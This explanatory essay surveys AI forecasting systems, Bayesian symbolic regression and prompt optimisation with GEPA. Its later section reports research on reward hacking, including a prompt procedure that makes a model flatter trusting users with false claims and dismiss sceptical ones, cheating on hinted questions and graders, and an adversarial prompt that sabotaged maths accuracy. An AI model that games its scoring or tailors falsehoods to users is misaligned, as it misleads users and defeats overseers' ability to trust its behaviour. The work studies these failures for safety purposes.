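A language model asked to pick the best of the ten forecasts scored 0.1191, worse than their average. A model that read all ten and wrote its own forecast without searching scored 0.1168, which also failed to beat the average, because it gave too much weight to unusual opinions. Only the supervisor that could search again beat the average, so at least part of its gain probably came from new evidence.

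Even that gain is uncertain. Alur and colleagues give the same score, 0.1076, for the complete system and for a test they describe as correcting the plain average. If both descriptions are right, the supervisor added nothing after the final correction. In preliminary tests for *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) found a similar supervisor worse than simple averaging.

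Averaging several runs can lose an insight that occurs in only one of them, because it treats the insight the same way as a random error. In one of Murphy's examples, the question was whether WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" on its website before July 2025. Five runs gave an average of 57%, but one of them gave 28%. That run had stayed at 65% through most of its searches. Just before submitting its forecast, the model combined two earlier findings, which suggested that the site used fixed map images that someone would have to edit by hand. The name did not appear in time. The average had a Brier score of 0.325 and the 28% run had 0.078, where lower is better.

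### Working out what the evidence implies

The WorldAtlas forecast improved because of more reasoning, not more evidence. Testing reasoning separately requires giving different methods the same evidence. Murphy did this on 80 ForecastBench questions, in a comparison that closely resembles Edwards's experiments with PIP.

In one method, the language model revised its probability directly after each search. In the other, the model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the event were going to happen, and then if it were not. A formula then added 0.5 to each rating and divided the first by the second, so ratings of 8 and 3 gave a likelihood ratio of about 2.4.

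Search results often repeat one another, so Murphy reduced the logarithm of every ratio by the same proportion. The best version of the formula kept 35% of each logarithm, so a ratio of 2.4 counted as about 1.4. Murphy reports that this version had a Brier score of about 0.117, compared with 0.088 for the model's own revisions. Ignoring the search results and using only the market price, or 50% where there was no market, scored 0.136. The formula did worse than the model's revisions even though Murphy chose the 35% weight on the same 80 questions, which should have favoured the formula.

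This doesn't show that the model reasons better than Bayes's rule, because the ratings were a rough substitute for likelihoods. In one version they were so poor that the best weight was zero. When Murphy asked for the ratio itself, the model often exaggerated it or got its direction wrong. As with the clinicians' estimates in Leeds, a correct calculation could not make up for bad likelihoods.

Murphy also had the model keep a written summary of the evidence for and against the event, along with its current probability estimate. On market questions, this lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025, and its forecasts varied much less from run to run. GPT-5.4 did not improve. The summary may have helped the model reason, but Murphy notes that it may also have led to better searches.

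### Correcting cautious forecasts

The final correction in the AIA system is

corrected log odds = √3 × original log odds.

Multiplying a forecast's log odds by about 1.73 turns 70% into 81% and 95% into 99.4%, and leaves 50% unchanged. This is a simple form of Platt scaling, which usually also adds a constant and sets both the multiplier and the constant from past forecasts.

The correction helps only if the original forecasts were too cautious. Suppose a model gives each event in a group a 70% chance. Changing those forecasts to 81% lowers its average Brier score by about 0.012 if 81% of the events happen, but raises it by the same amount if 70% happen.

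Results differ accordingly. In the AIA test, the correction improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Metaculus, a forecasting site, tried a fitted version on AI forecasts from early 2025, and its review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports an average improvement of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same multiplier of √3 to another set of AI forecasts, and the score worsened from 0.152 to 0.154. Murphy found no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

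*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) compares models trained for its task with models that weren't. Fitted corrections to the models' probabilities lowered the Brier scores of the four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102 and those of the three trained models by at most 0.007. The corrections barely changed how well any model distinguished events that happened from those that didn't. After correction, the best trained model scored 0.171 and Claude Opus 5, one of the untrained models, scored 0.200, so training had improved the model in a way that rescaling probabilities couldn't.

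An average can be too cautious even when no individual forecast is, so an improvement from the correction doesn't necessarily mean the individual forecasts were biased. Suppose two people start at even odds, and each has a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Both correctly say 75%, and so does their average, but the two pieces of evidence together justify 90%. Doubling the log odds of the average gives 90%. Alur and colleagues' correction also improved the superforecasters' median, and the best multiplier was 1.72, almost the same as the one they used for the AI.

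The formula also can't separate weak evidence from a low prior. The reader in the earlier example started at odds of 1 to 99 and gave each item half its weight. After 20 items she was at 1 to 38, when the right answer was 1 to 14.7. Doubling her log odds would give about 1 to 1,460, because it would double the weight of her prior as well as her evidence.

A fair comparison also has to correct both sides' forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* criticises an earlier comparison for correcting only the model's. On 177 questions, the model scored 0.0999 before correction, behind a human crowd at 0.0952, and 0.0934 after it, ahead of the crowd's uncorrected score. The AIA system stayed ahead of the superforecasters even when Alur and colleagues adjusted the superforecasters' forecasts with the multiplier that most improved their score.

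### Answers that leak

Most component tests use questions whose answers are already known, since waiting for new events is slow. An AI forecaster may then find the answer instead of predicting it. The answer may be in its training data, for example, and a model that has read about an event can't reliably ignore it. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models told to pretend they didn't know the outcome forecast differently from models that really didn't know.

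Search can also give a forecaster information from after the cutoff date. In a search limited to information from before 21 July 2024, Alur and colleagues asked about the share price of the fashion company Tapestry. The search service returned the price from July 2025, because the page it read displayed live prices. A search about a chess player's rating with the same cutoff returned tournament results from 2025, because the service had read the current version of his Wikipedia page.

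Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained later information. The share of questions affected can be much larger. If a question involves 20 independent results, the chance that at least one contains later information is 28%. With another model, OpenAI's OSS-120b, which had appeared to be the best they tried, 17% of the searches returned later information and 57% of the benchmark was affected.

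For the main system, a language model flagged suspicious results. Leaving out the forecasts that relied on them changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. This is reassuring, but a manual check of 502 results showed that the language model had missed 9 of the 25 leaks. The live test on 64 markets avoids the problem because nobody knew the answers yet. The system scored 0.100 in that test, slightly better than the market price's 0.111, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

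### Forecasts that copy the crowd

A market price combines the evidence and judgement of many traders, so a system with access to the price may look skilful without doing much forecasting. Alur and colleagues tested this on 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets.

| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096, which was better than the model that had the price but couldn't search. The system with search beat the price, but on 1,610 forecasts about more actively traded markets it was less accurate, scoring 0.126 against the price's 0.111. A mixture that gave about a third of the weight to the system and two-thirds to the price scored 0.106 on those forecasts, so the system still added useful information to the price.

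*Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that models of very different ability, including Claude Opus 4.5, all made forecasts close to the crowd's when they could see the price, and none reliably beat the crowd. In the paper's main tests, the models therefore can't see the price.

Murphy's system had access to the market price and scored better than it on 200 market questions, but chance could explain the difference. On 200 questions about data series, the system scored about 0.139, compared with 0.174 for forecasts based only on how often similar events had happened, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap.

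### Where AI forecasters stand

The AIA system's lead over the superforecasters on ForecastBench was small enough to be due to chance. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

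The institute last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would compare with AI systems on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a human record that stopped two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the institute also says the estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to ask superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

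*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August had done worse on market questions than the market price, a crowd forecast they were given. None reliably beat the price after allowing for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

Metaculus compares a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions that are still open. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The AI team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the last difference was far too small to show that either side was better. However, four of the ten Pros individually beat every AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems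 scored −12.1, so adding weaker forecasters to an average can make it much worse.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the seasonal Metaculus Cup that ended on 5 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI systems took the top two places. Jeffrey Liang, a man in Texas, built the winning system alone and says he spent less than 150 hours on it. The cup covers only about four months, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, so the win is weaker evidence than Metaculus's comparison with the Pros.

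These results suggest that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as leading human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. The people in these comparisons may have had help from AI, since *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the Pros use language models.

### Why the prior is not purely human

These systems learned mainly from human writing and now do better than most people, which is good evidence that learning from people does not limit a system to ordinary human performance. They are only partial evidence about what a system with human priors can do, because none of them has purely human priors.

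Human writing includes what people found plausible beforehand, what happened, and what they concluded. A model that has read about thousands of elections has learned from their results, so its first forecast for a new election is partly a posterior. How it generalises from those elections also depends on the neural network, as in the example of the huskies on snow.

Developers then train the model further, some on human ratings, which Alur and colleagues suspect made models hedge, and others directly on outcomes. In outcome training, the model forecasts the answers to past questions, and the training strengthens whatever produced the better scores. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Foresight-32B, trained this way, scored 0.179 on questions kept out of its training, while a much larger model without this training scored 0.211 (lower is better). Such training could correct a mistaken human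 assumption or replace a sound one, and the developers would see only that the scores had improved.

The component tests don't show whether the models' priors are better than people's, because they change the evidence, the number of runs or the final correction and leave the prior the same. If *Tetlock Among the Machines* is right that AI judgement is worse than human judgement, these systems matched the best human forecasters through reading and analysis, despite having priors no better than a person's. But training on outcomes may have given some of them better priors than people have, and their scores are consistent with that too.

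The questions are also easier to learn from than the ones Christiano designed his method for. Most resolve within months and resemble earlier questions with known answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly better on ordinary questions than on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people are still better than AI at questions that take years to resolve, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

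## A program that searches for equations with a prior taken from human formulas

Roger Guimerà, Marta Sales-Pardo and colleagues introduced the Bayesian machine scientist, a program that searches for equations, in *A Bayesian machine scientist* (2020). They took its prior from formulas that people had written and left the updating and searching to a computer. The prior fits on one line, whereas nobody can write down the prior that a large language model acquires in training.

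The program performs symbolic regression. Suppose an engineer has measured the friction in a pipe at many speeds and wants an equation that predicts friction from speed. In ordinary regression, she chooses the form of the equation, such as a straight line, and a computer finds the numbers that best fit her measurements. In symbolic regression, the computer also searches for the form. The number of possible forms grows so quickly with their length that a person could consider only a tiny fraction of them.

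### Counting operations in Wikipedia's formulas

Guimerà and colleagues collected 4,080 formulas from Wikipedia and counted how often each operation, such as addition or the sine function, appeared in them. In their prior, the probability of an equation is proportional to

exp[−Σ (αn + βn²)], where the sum runs over all the operations.

Here n is the number of times an operation appears in the equation, and each operation has its own α and β. The researchers chose these values so that equations drawn at random from the prior would contain each operation as often, on average, as the Wikipedia formulas do. They also matched the average of n², because the average of n is the same whether every formula contains one sine or one formula in ten contains ten and the rest contain none. Many priors would match both averages, so the researchers used the one with maximum entropy, which adds as little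 information as possible beyond those averages.

An equation's prior penalty is the negative logarithm of its prior probability. Each added operation generally raises the penalty, and the equations with the smallest penalty have no operations, such as "y is constant". Any equation built from the listed operations has a prior probability above zero, so enough data can outweigh its penalty.

### Scoring an equation

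The program gives each equation a score, and lower scores are better:

score = N ln s + ½(k + 1) ln N + prior cost.

N is the number of observations, s is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the observations and the equation's predictions, and k is the number of constants the program can adjust. The score leaves out a term that is the same for every equation. The difference between two scores is approximately the logarithm of the posterior odds between the two equations.

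The middle term is there because an equation with many adjustable constants may fit well for a few values of those constants and badly for all the others. Bayes's rule averages the fit over all possible values, and the term approximates how much this averaging penalizes the equation.

The score has the same structure as Christiano's formula for choosing Z, with an equation in place of the text. A computer can calculate exactly what an equation implies, so the program doesn't depend on people interpreting a text correctly. However, it can consider only hypotheses that can be written as equations.

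### Searching by random changes

The program starts with an equation and makes a random change to it. For example, it might turn a × x into a + x, add a term to get a × x + z, or replace a part to get a × exp(z). It then finds the best constants for the new equation and calculates its score.

The program keeps any change that improves the score, and it keeps a change that worsens the score by d points with a probability of about e to the power of −d. This is 14% for a change that is two points worse and about 1 in 22,000 for one that is ten points worse. Keeping some bad changes lets the program move away from an equation that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. This procedure, called the Metropolis algorithm, visits each equation in proportion to its posterior probability if it runs for long enough.

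The program also runs several copies of the search at once, some of which accept bad changes more readily, and lets them swap equations. *Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations* (2025) uses the same search and extends the program to equations that describe how a system changes over time.

A search of practical length may never reach the best equation. An equation the program never reaches has no effect on its forecasts, like a hypothesis a person never thinks of.

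### A straight line or exponential growth

Suppose a biologist measures a growing colony of bacteria over a short period. A straight line, y = a + b × x, fits the measurements almost as well as exponential growth, y = a × exp(b × x). Both equations have two adjustable constants, so the middle term of the score is the same.

Suppose also that the prior gives the line a penalty of 6 points and the exponential a penalty of 11, both invented for this example. The line is then about 148 times as probable as the exponential before any measurements. The typical error is 1.05 for the line and 1.00 for the exponential, so each observation favours the exponential by ln(1.05/1.00), or about 0.049 points.

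| Observations | Exponential's advantage in fit | Line's advantage in prior cost | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 5 | 56 to 1 for the line |
| 60 | 2.9 | 5 | 8 to 1 for the line |
| 200 | 9.8 | 5 | 117 to 1 for the exponential |
| 400 | 19.5 | 5 | 2 million to 1 for the exponential |

The two are about equal after 102 observations. If the exponential needed one more adjustable constant, the middle term would penalize it too, and the two would be equal after about 154 observations.

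With only 20 observations, the choice between the equations depends mainly on the prior. The equations give similar predictions within the period the biologist measured, but at much later times the exponential rises far above the line.

### Tests against other methods

Guimerà and colleagues compared their program with three other equation finders, Eureqa, EPLEX and EFS, and reported that it predicted new data more accurately than existing methods. But in one test on artificial data, they drew the true equation from the program's own prior, which is the most favourable case for the program because the prior is then exactly right.

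*Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2025) describes a later comparison on simpler equations. The researchers ran their program and PySR, a popular equation finder, with PySR on its default settings, on data generated from the line y = −2.3 + 4.1x. The datasets had 10, 100 or 1,000 observations and four levels of random measurement error. Both programs found the line when the errors were small. When the errors were large, PySR chose equations that were far too complicated, while the Bayesian program sometimes chose one that was too simple. The extra error this caused was small compared with the measurement error.

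They then generated data in which y was always 31 apart from measurement error. The Bayesian program recognised this in all 12 combinations of sample size and error level, and PySR recognised it in none.

PySR failed because of its rule for choosing among the equations it finds, so a different rule would help but searching more equations would not. PySR finds the best equation at each level of complexity, then selects the one where added complexity brings the sharpest improvement. This rule can never select a constant, because there is no simpler equation for a constant to improve on.

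### Friction in rough pipes

In 1933, the engineer Johann Nikuradse published measurements of the friction on turbulent water in pipes that he had roughened with sand. *New Equation for Predicting Pipe Friction Coefficients* counts 362 measurements at six levels of roughness. Friction depends on the roughness and on the Reynolds number, which rises with the speed of the flow and the width of the pipe. Nobody has found the exact relationship.

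Physicists have tried to simplify the problem by combining the variables so that the curves for all six levels of roughness fall on a single curve. They call this a data collapse. *A Bayesian machine scientist to compare data collapses for the Nikuradse dataset* (Reichardt, Pallarès and colleagues, 2020) tested five such proposals. One came from Nikuradse's supervisor, Ludwig Prandtl, in the 1930s, and the others date from 2006 onwards. For each proposal, the program searched for the most plausible equation for the single curve. The researchers then converted that equation back to the original variables and measured its error.

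Prandtl's proposal did best. Three of the newer ones fitted the combined curve closely but missed important features of the original measurements. They stretched the scales so much that the gaps between the pipes were no longer visible. Researchers usually judge a collapse by how well the points appear to line up, so they could easily overlook this problem.

Critics had also argued that Prandtl's proposal did not fit newer experiments at Princeton with smoother pipes. The program found one equation that fitted both the old and the new data if some of its constants could differ between pipes.

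In this study, people supplied the combinations of variables, and the program worked out how good each could be. It assessed them better than visual inspection did, but it did not solve the original problem. It found several almost equally plausible equations for each combination, and *Exploring Multi-view Symbolic Regression methods in physical sciences* (2025) still describes the data as very difficult to model.

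### When measurement error hides the equation

Even with a perfect search, the program can fail because the data contain too much noise, meaning random error in the measurements. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, calculated the noise level at which this happens.

They compared the true equation with the most plausible equation under the prior, which is a constant. The true equation fits better, but it has a higher prior cost and usually more adjustable constants. As the noise grows, its advantage in fit shrinks, and eventually the constant gets the better score. This happens when the noise exceeds

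V / √(exp(q) − 1), where q = [2C + (k − 1) ln N] / N.

V is the standard deviation of the true equation's values over the range of the measurements, C is the extra penalty the prior gives that equation compared with the constant, and k is the number of adjustable constants in the equation. The table shows the formula's results for k = 3.

| Observations | Extra prior cost | Noise limit, as a multiple of V |
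|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 16 |

An extra penalty of 10 means the prior favours the constant by about 22,000 to 1. In this example, removing that penalty helps slightly less than collecting four times as many observations. Searching more equations does not change the limit.

The formula gives an upper bound, because some other equation may outscore the true one before the constant does. In the researchers' experiments, the change happened close to the bound. For one equation, they generated 40 data sets of 100 observations at each noise level. The true equation had the best score in every data set when the noise was low, but in almost none when the noise was above 2.

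These experiments also show how to tell a failure of search from the other failures. The researchers knew the true equation, so they could calculate its score even when the program had not found it. If the true equation scores better than anything the program found, the search has failed. If another equation scores better than the true one, more searching would not help, and only more data, better data or a different prior could.

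Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues conclude that above the limit no method can identify the true equation from the data alone. But the limit depends on the prior. A physicist with a theoretical reason to expect the true equation would give it a higher prior probability and could recognise it at a higher noise level. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo base the claim on the result that no method can beat Bayes's rule on average when equations are drawn from the prior. A method that happened to favour the right equation would do better on that equation and worse on others.

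Failing to find the true equation does not always make predictions worse. Very high noise causes nearly all the error in predicting the next measurement, so the constant predicts about as well as the true equation would. At low noise, the program's predictions were also nearly as good as possible, while a small neural network's error stopped falling. The program did worst around the limit, where several different equations had similar scores.

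### Changing the prior or the search

The Wikipedia prior depends on how many times each operation appears in a formula, but not on how the operations are arranged. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors for symbolic regression*, point out that it gives sin(sin(x + z)) the same probability as sin(x) + sin(z), because each contains two sines and one addition, although a physicist would find the second far more plausible. Their prior also accounts for which operations appear inside which others, and they trained it on 161 well-known scientific equations. It is a very simple language model that estimates probabilities by counting short sequences.

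*Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that Bartlett and colleagues tested their prior on a complete list of candidate equations. Because the program didn't have to search for candidates, any change in its choice had to come from the scoring. The new prior ranked accurate but implausible expressions, such as x to the power of x, lower.

Other researchers have improved the search instead. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to propose equations in proportion to their posterior probability. Its average predictions fitted better than those of another equation-sampling method.

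Large language models have learned from far more scientific writing than either collection of formulas contains. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, tested several ways of using this knowledge on 74 physics equations and seven harder problems. In one version, the language model wrote the equations and a computer only fitted their constants. In another, the model chose the variables and operations to try, PySR searched for equations within those limits, and fixed numerical rules determined which equations to keep. They also ran PySR alone.

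Predictions on the physics equations were more accurate when the language model only directed the search than when PySR worked alone or the language model wrote the equations itself. When the model wrote the equations, it did almost perfectly on some familiar forms but failed badly on unusual ones, such as those for bacterial growth and for how materials stretch under stress. It kept trying to fit familiar equations to data that followed other equations.

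Both the prior and the search seem to have mattered, since the language model and PySR did better together than either did alone. The comparison with PySR alone is an imperfect test of the prior, because only the guided version used results from earlier rounds and simplified its final equations. Choosing which operations to allow in a round shortens the search, but it also gives zero probability in that round to any equation that needs an excluded operation.

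*LLM-ACES* (2026) separates the effects of the program's parts more directly, on 30 systems that change over time. The full program, in which a language model suggests families of operations, had large errors on four systems when predicting beyond the original data. When the researchers replaced the language model with a rule that learned only from which operations had worked so far, the number of such systems rose to seven. The full program also chooses new data by looking for cases where the leading equations disagree. Replacing this method with random choice gave the highest typical errors of all the versions. By that measure, better data mattered at least as much as the language model's prior, although the language model did more to prevent the worst failures.

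A language model may also succeed because it remembers the answer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that standard tests often use famous equations that the models have probably seen in training. On a benchmark of altered and invented problems designed to prevent recall, the best systems found fewer than half of the equations exactly. In a comparison with PySR, a remembered equation would look like the result of a good prior, but the model would have succeeded because it had evidence that PySR doesn't have.

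### Formulas that people kept

Wikipedia's formulas are mostly ones that people found useful enough to keep, often after testing them against data, so they do not directly record what anyone believes. The collection leaves out most of the equations that scientists considered plausible and then rejected. The prior therefore already contains some of the results of past research, as an AI forecaster's prior does. Which formulas appear may also depend on what interests the encyclopedia's editors.

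*(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) describes two hopes behind priors of this kind. The first is that the known equations successfully describe something relevant to the new problem, and the second is that their success is reflected in the combinations of operations they contain. Both are reasonable within physics, but less certain when someone uses the same prior for psychology or the movement of people between cities.

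The data sets are also tiny compared with the ones Christiano had in mind. An engineer could easily read all 362 of Nikuradse's measurements, but she could not fit thousands of equations to them and score each one consistently. The program is therefore good evidence that a computer using a prior taken from human work can get more than a person can from the same small data set. It doesn't test whether people could supply a usable prior for billions of varied examples.

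## Learning that must be written in plain language

The Bayesian machine scientist can consider only hypotheses that can be written as an equation. Christiano's method, in its simplest form, is similarly restricted, because everything it learns must be written in words that a person can read. Some of what the data show may be impossible to put into words, so this restriction could limit a system even if it had a good prior, plentiful evidence and a perfect search.

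Researchers can estimate how much this restriction reduces performance by having a language model learn the same task in two ways. One is to change the model's weights. The other is prompt optimisation, which keeps the weights fixed and searches for a better system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before each task.

### How GEPA rewrites instructions

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a prompt optimiser whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto. It starts with a simple prompt and repeats four steps:

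1. It picks one of the prompts found so far and runs the model with it on a few training tasks.
2. It scores the results and collects any written feedback, such as the error messages from a computer program that failed to run.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the attempts, the scores and the feedback, and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. If the new version scores better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a separate set of tasks and adds it to the collection.

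When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the separate set.

GEPA chooses which prompt to revise with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each prompt has the top score. If one prompt solves seven of ten tasks and another solves only the other three, GEPA would revise the first 70% of the time and the second 30%. A search that kept revising the first might never find what made the second one work. On four sets of tasks, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the best average.

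### Instructions compared with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small language model with 8 billion weights. GRPO had 24,000 scored attempts at each set of tasks.

| Tasks | Original prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA | GEPA's trials |
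|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Getting outside help without revealing private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME-2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
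| Other mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA did better on five of the six tests, and by about six points on average. Reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics, but that test has only 30 problems, so the six-point lead amounts to about two problems. GEPA spent most of its trials checking prompts, and needed only 79 to 737 training trials to reach its best results.

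One HotpotQA prompt shows how a few words can help so much. The model searches for documents twice, and the original instruction for the second search was one line asking for a query. GEPA's version includes the advice that if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should be about the region. The model already knew how to write such a query, so the prompt only had to tell it when to. A prompt of this length could not have contained thousands of unrelated facts, such as the rates for 5,000 towns.

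Much of what GEPA wrote for one model also helped another. Prompts it developed with Qwen3 8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 62.0, while prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2. About three-quarters of the gain therefore didn't depend on developing the prompts with GPT-4.1 Mini.

These results are good evidence that a system can learn quickly in words, but they say less about how much it could eventually learn, and they don't show that words can hold as much as weights. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of trials for reinforcement learning, so 24,000 may have been too few to show its full potential. GEPA also got more information from each trial, because its language model could read written feedback while reinforcement learning received only a score.

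Prompt optimisation can also fail for reasons unrelated to the limits of language. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, report that its effectiveness varies widely between tasks. They split the variation in scores into the part due to chance in the model's responses and the part due to differences between prompts. If most of the variation is due to chance, the search can't reliably identify the better prompt. For example, if one prompt succeeds 65% of the time and another 60%, the better one will fail to outscore the other in about a third of comparisons that use 50 trials per prompt.

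The search can also go wrong when it starts from a bad prompt. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave GEPA a defective prompt for school mathematics problems, and GEPA's revisions lowered accuracy from 23.8% to 13.5%.

### Prompts that describe how to cheat

A model that learns by reinforcement may exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing what its developers want, which researchers call reward hacking. If the strategy is in the weights, nobody can simply read it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, used GEPA to find out whether such strategies would be easier to see in a prompt. They built three environments, or sets of tasks, with deliberately flawed scoring:

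- **Hinted questions.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The scoring rewarded the model for following the hint when there was one and for answering correctly when there wasn't.
- **Targeted flattery.** Simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas. Notes on their past conversations showed that some trusted AI advice uncritically and others were sceptical. The scoring rewarded the model for agreeing with the trusting users.
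- **Word chains.** The model linked words through familiar phrases, as in rock, roll, dice (from "rock and roll" and "roll the dice"), and then criticised its own chain. Another language model read the criticism before grading the chain, so admitting a flaw could lower the score.

In all three, most of the prompts that led to frequent cheating described how to cheat. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to cheat about as often mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. The difference was clearest in the flattery tasks. One prompt there gave a complete procedure, which told the model to check the notes for signs of trust, then call the suspicion a delusion or a reaction to stress if the user was sceptical, or confirm it and cite security reports if the user was trusting. The models trained by reinforcement almost never mentioned treating the two kinds of user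 differently.

A strategy written in plain language can still be a bad one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that prompt optimisation can write a scoring shortcut into instructions that a system then reuses on future inputs. But someone can edit the prompt. When Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the parts that described cheating, the models given the edited prompts generally cheated less. They scored lower under the flawed rules but higher on what the researchers wanted. The researchers also developed a way to remove instructions that don't affect the reward, which makes the remaining prompt easier to inspect.

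### Where the prompts fell short

In two of the three environments, GEPA found no prompt that earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be inherently hard to express in language. They also suggest that the gap may come from how the two methods search, since GEPA makes a few large changes to a prompt while reinforcement learning makes many small changes to the weights.

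These explanations have different implications for Christiano's method. If the right words exist and GEPA failed to find them, a better search would close the gap. If no such words exist, the gap will remain as long as the system has to express what it learns in text.

One of their experiments helps separate the two causes. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, then showed GEPA's language model examples of how the trained model handled the tasks. GEPA then found better prompts and closed part of the gap, even when the examples left out the trained model's reasoning. At least part of the original gap therefore arose because the search had missed better prompts that existed. The rest could have either cause. Biddulph and Carroll think there is plenty of room for improvement, for instance by training the language model that writes the prompts, or by teaching the trained model to explain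 what it has learned.

A prompt that works well may still leave out something that matters. In an early version of the word-chain tasks, the instructions asked for criticism "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote none, even before any optimisation. Because the model already had this habit, a prompt didn't need to mention it. Biddulph and Carroll had to strengthen the instructions so that the model started out behaving properly and any cheating would have to come from the prompt. Christiano's text Z would have the same gap, since it leaves out whatever its readers already believe or do by habit.

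Some prompts caused cheating without describing it. After the editing model deleted the main instructions for flattery, one prompt still recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which tended to make the model support users' false beliefs with pseudoscience. In the hinted questions, some hints were fake grading scripts. Calling the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could probably notice such phrases, because each search produces only one prompt to inspect.

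### How this differs from learning the prior

One commenter, who knew of no experiments on imitative generalisation, said Biddulph and Carroll's work had big similarities to it. In both, a computer searches for a text and scores it by how well a reader performs with it. Unlike in imitative generalisation, no person judges how plausible GEPA's prompts are, and a language model reads them instead of a person.

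Without a judgement of plausibility, GEPA has no basis for choosing between two prompts that score equally well. Given Barnes's photographs of huskies on snow, it could return a prompt about wolf-like dogs or one about white pixels, depending on which its language model happened to generate first.

Editing a prompt after the search also brings in outside judgement, but deleting an instruction amounts to giving it a prior of zero, while Christiano's formula would only penalise it. The flattery strategy is objectionable on moral grounds, and a judgement of plausibility might not have caught it, because the prompt accurately described what earned reward.

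The difference in readers matters because a language model can react to a text in ways a person wouldn't. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and had it search for harmless-looking additions that would make a model do worse. It found a prompt that mixed the usual instructions with trivia that a person would probably have ignored, such as the fact that honey never spoils. With this prompt, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder "\<final answer\>" from the instructions instead of a number.

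An effective prompt may therefore be of little use to a human reader. Some other optimisers search by calculating how each change to the text would affect the model, and can produce strings that look random to people. To find out what a person could learn from GEPA's prompts, researchers would have to give the prompts to people and score their answers.

### The probability of a prompt as a prior

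A language model can supply a prior over prompts, because it assigns a probability to any piece of text. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, use this to calculate how much worse a prompt might do on new cases than on the examples used to choose it. A standard result called a PAC-Bayes bound gives, for a single prompt,

true error ≤ training error + √[(−ln P + ln(m/δ)) / 2m].

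P is the prior probability of the prompt, m is the number of training examples and δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. A prompt with a low P gets a weaker guarantee, because a search through many improbable prompts could find one that fits the examples by luck.

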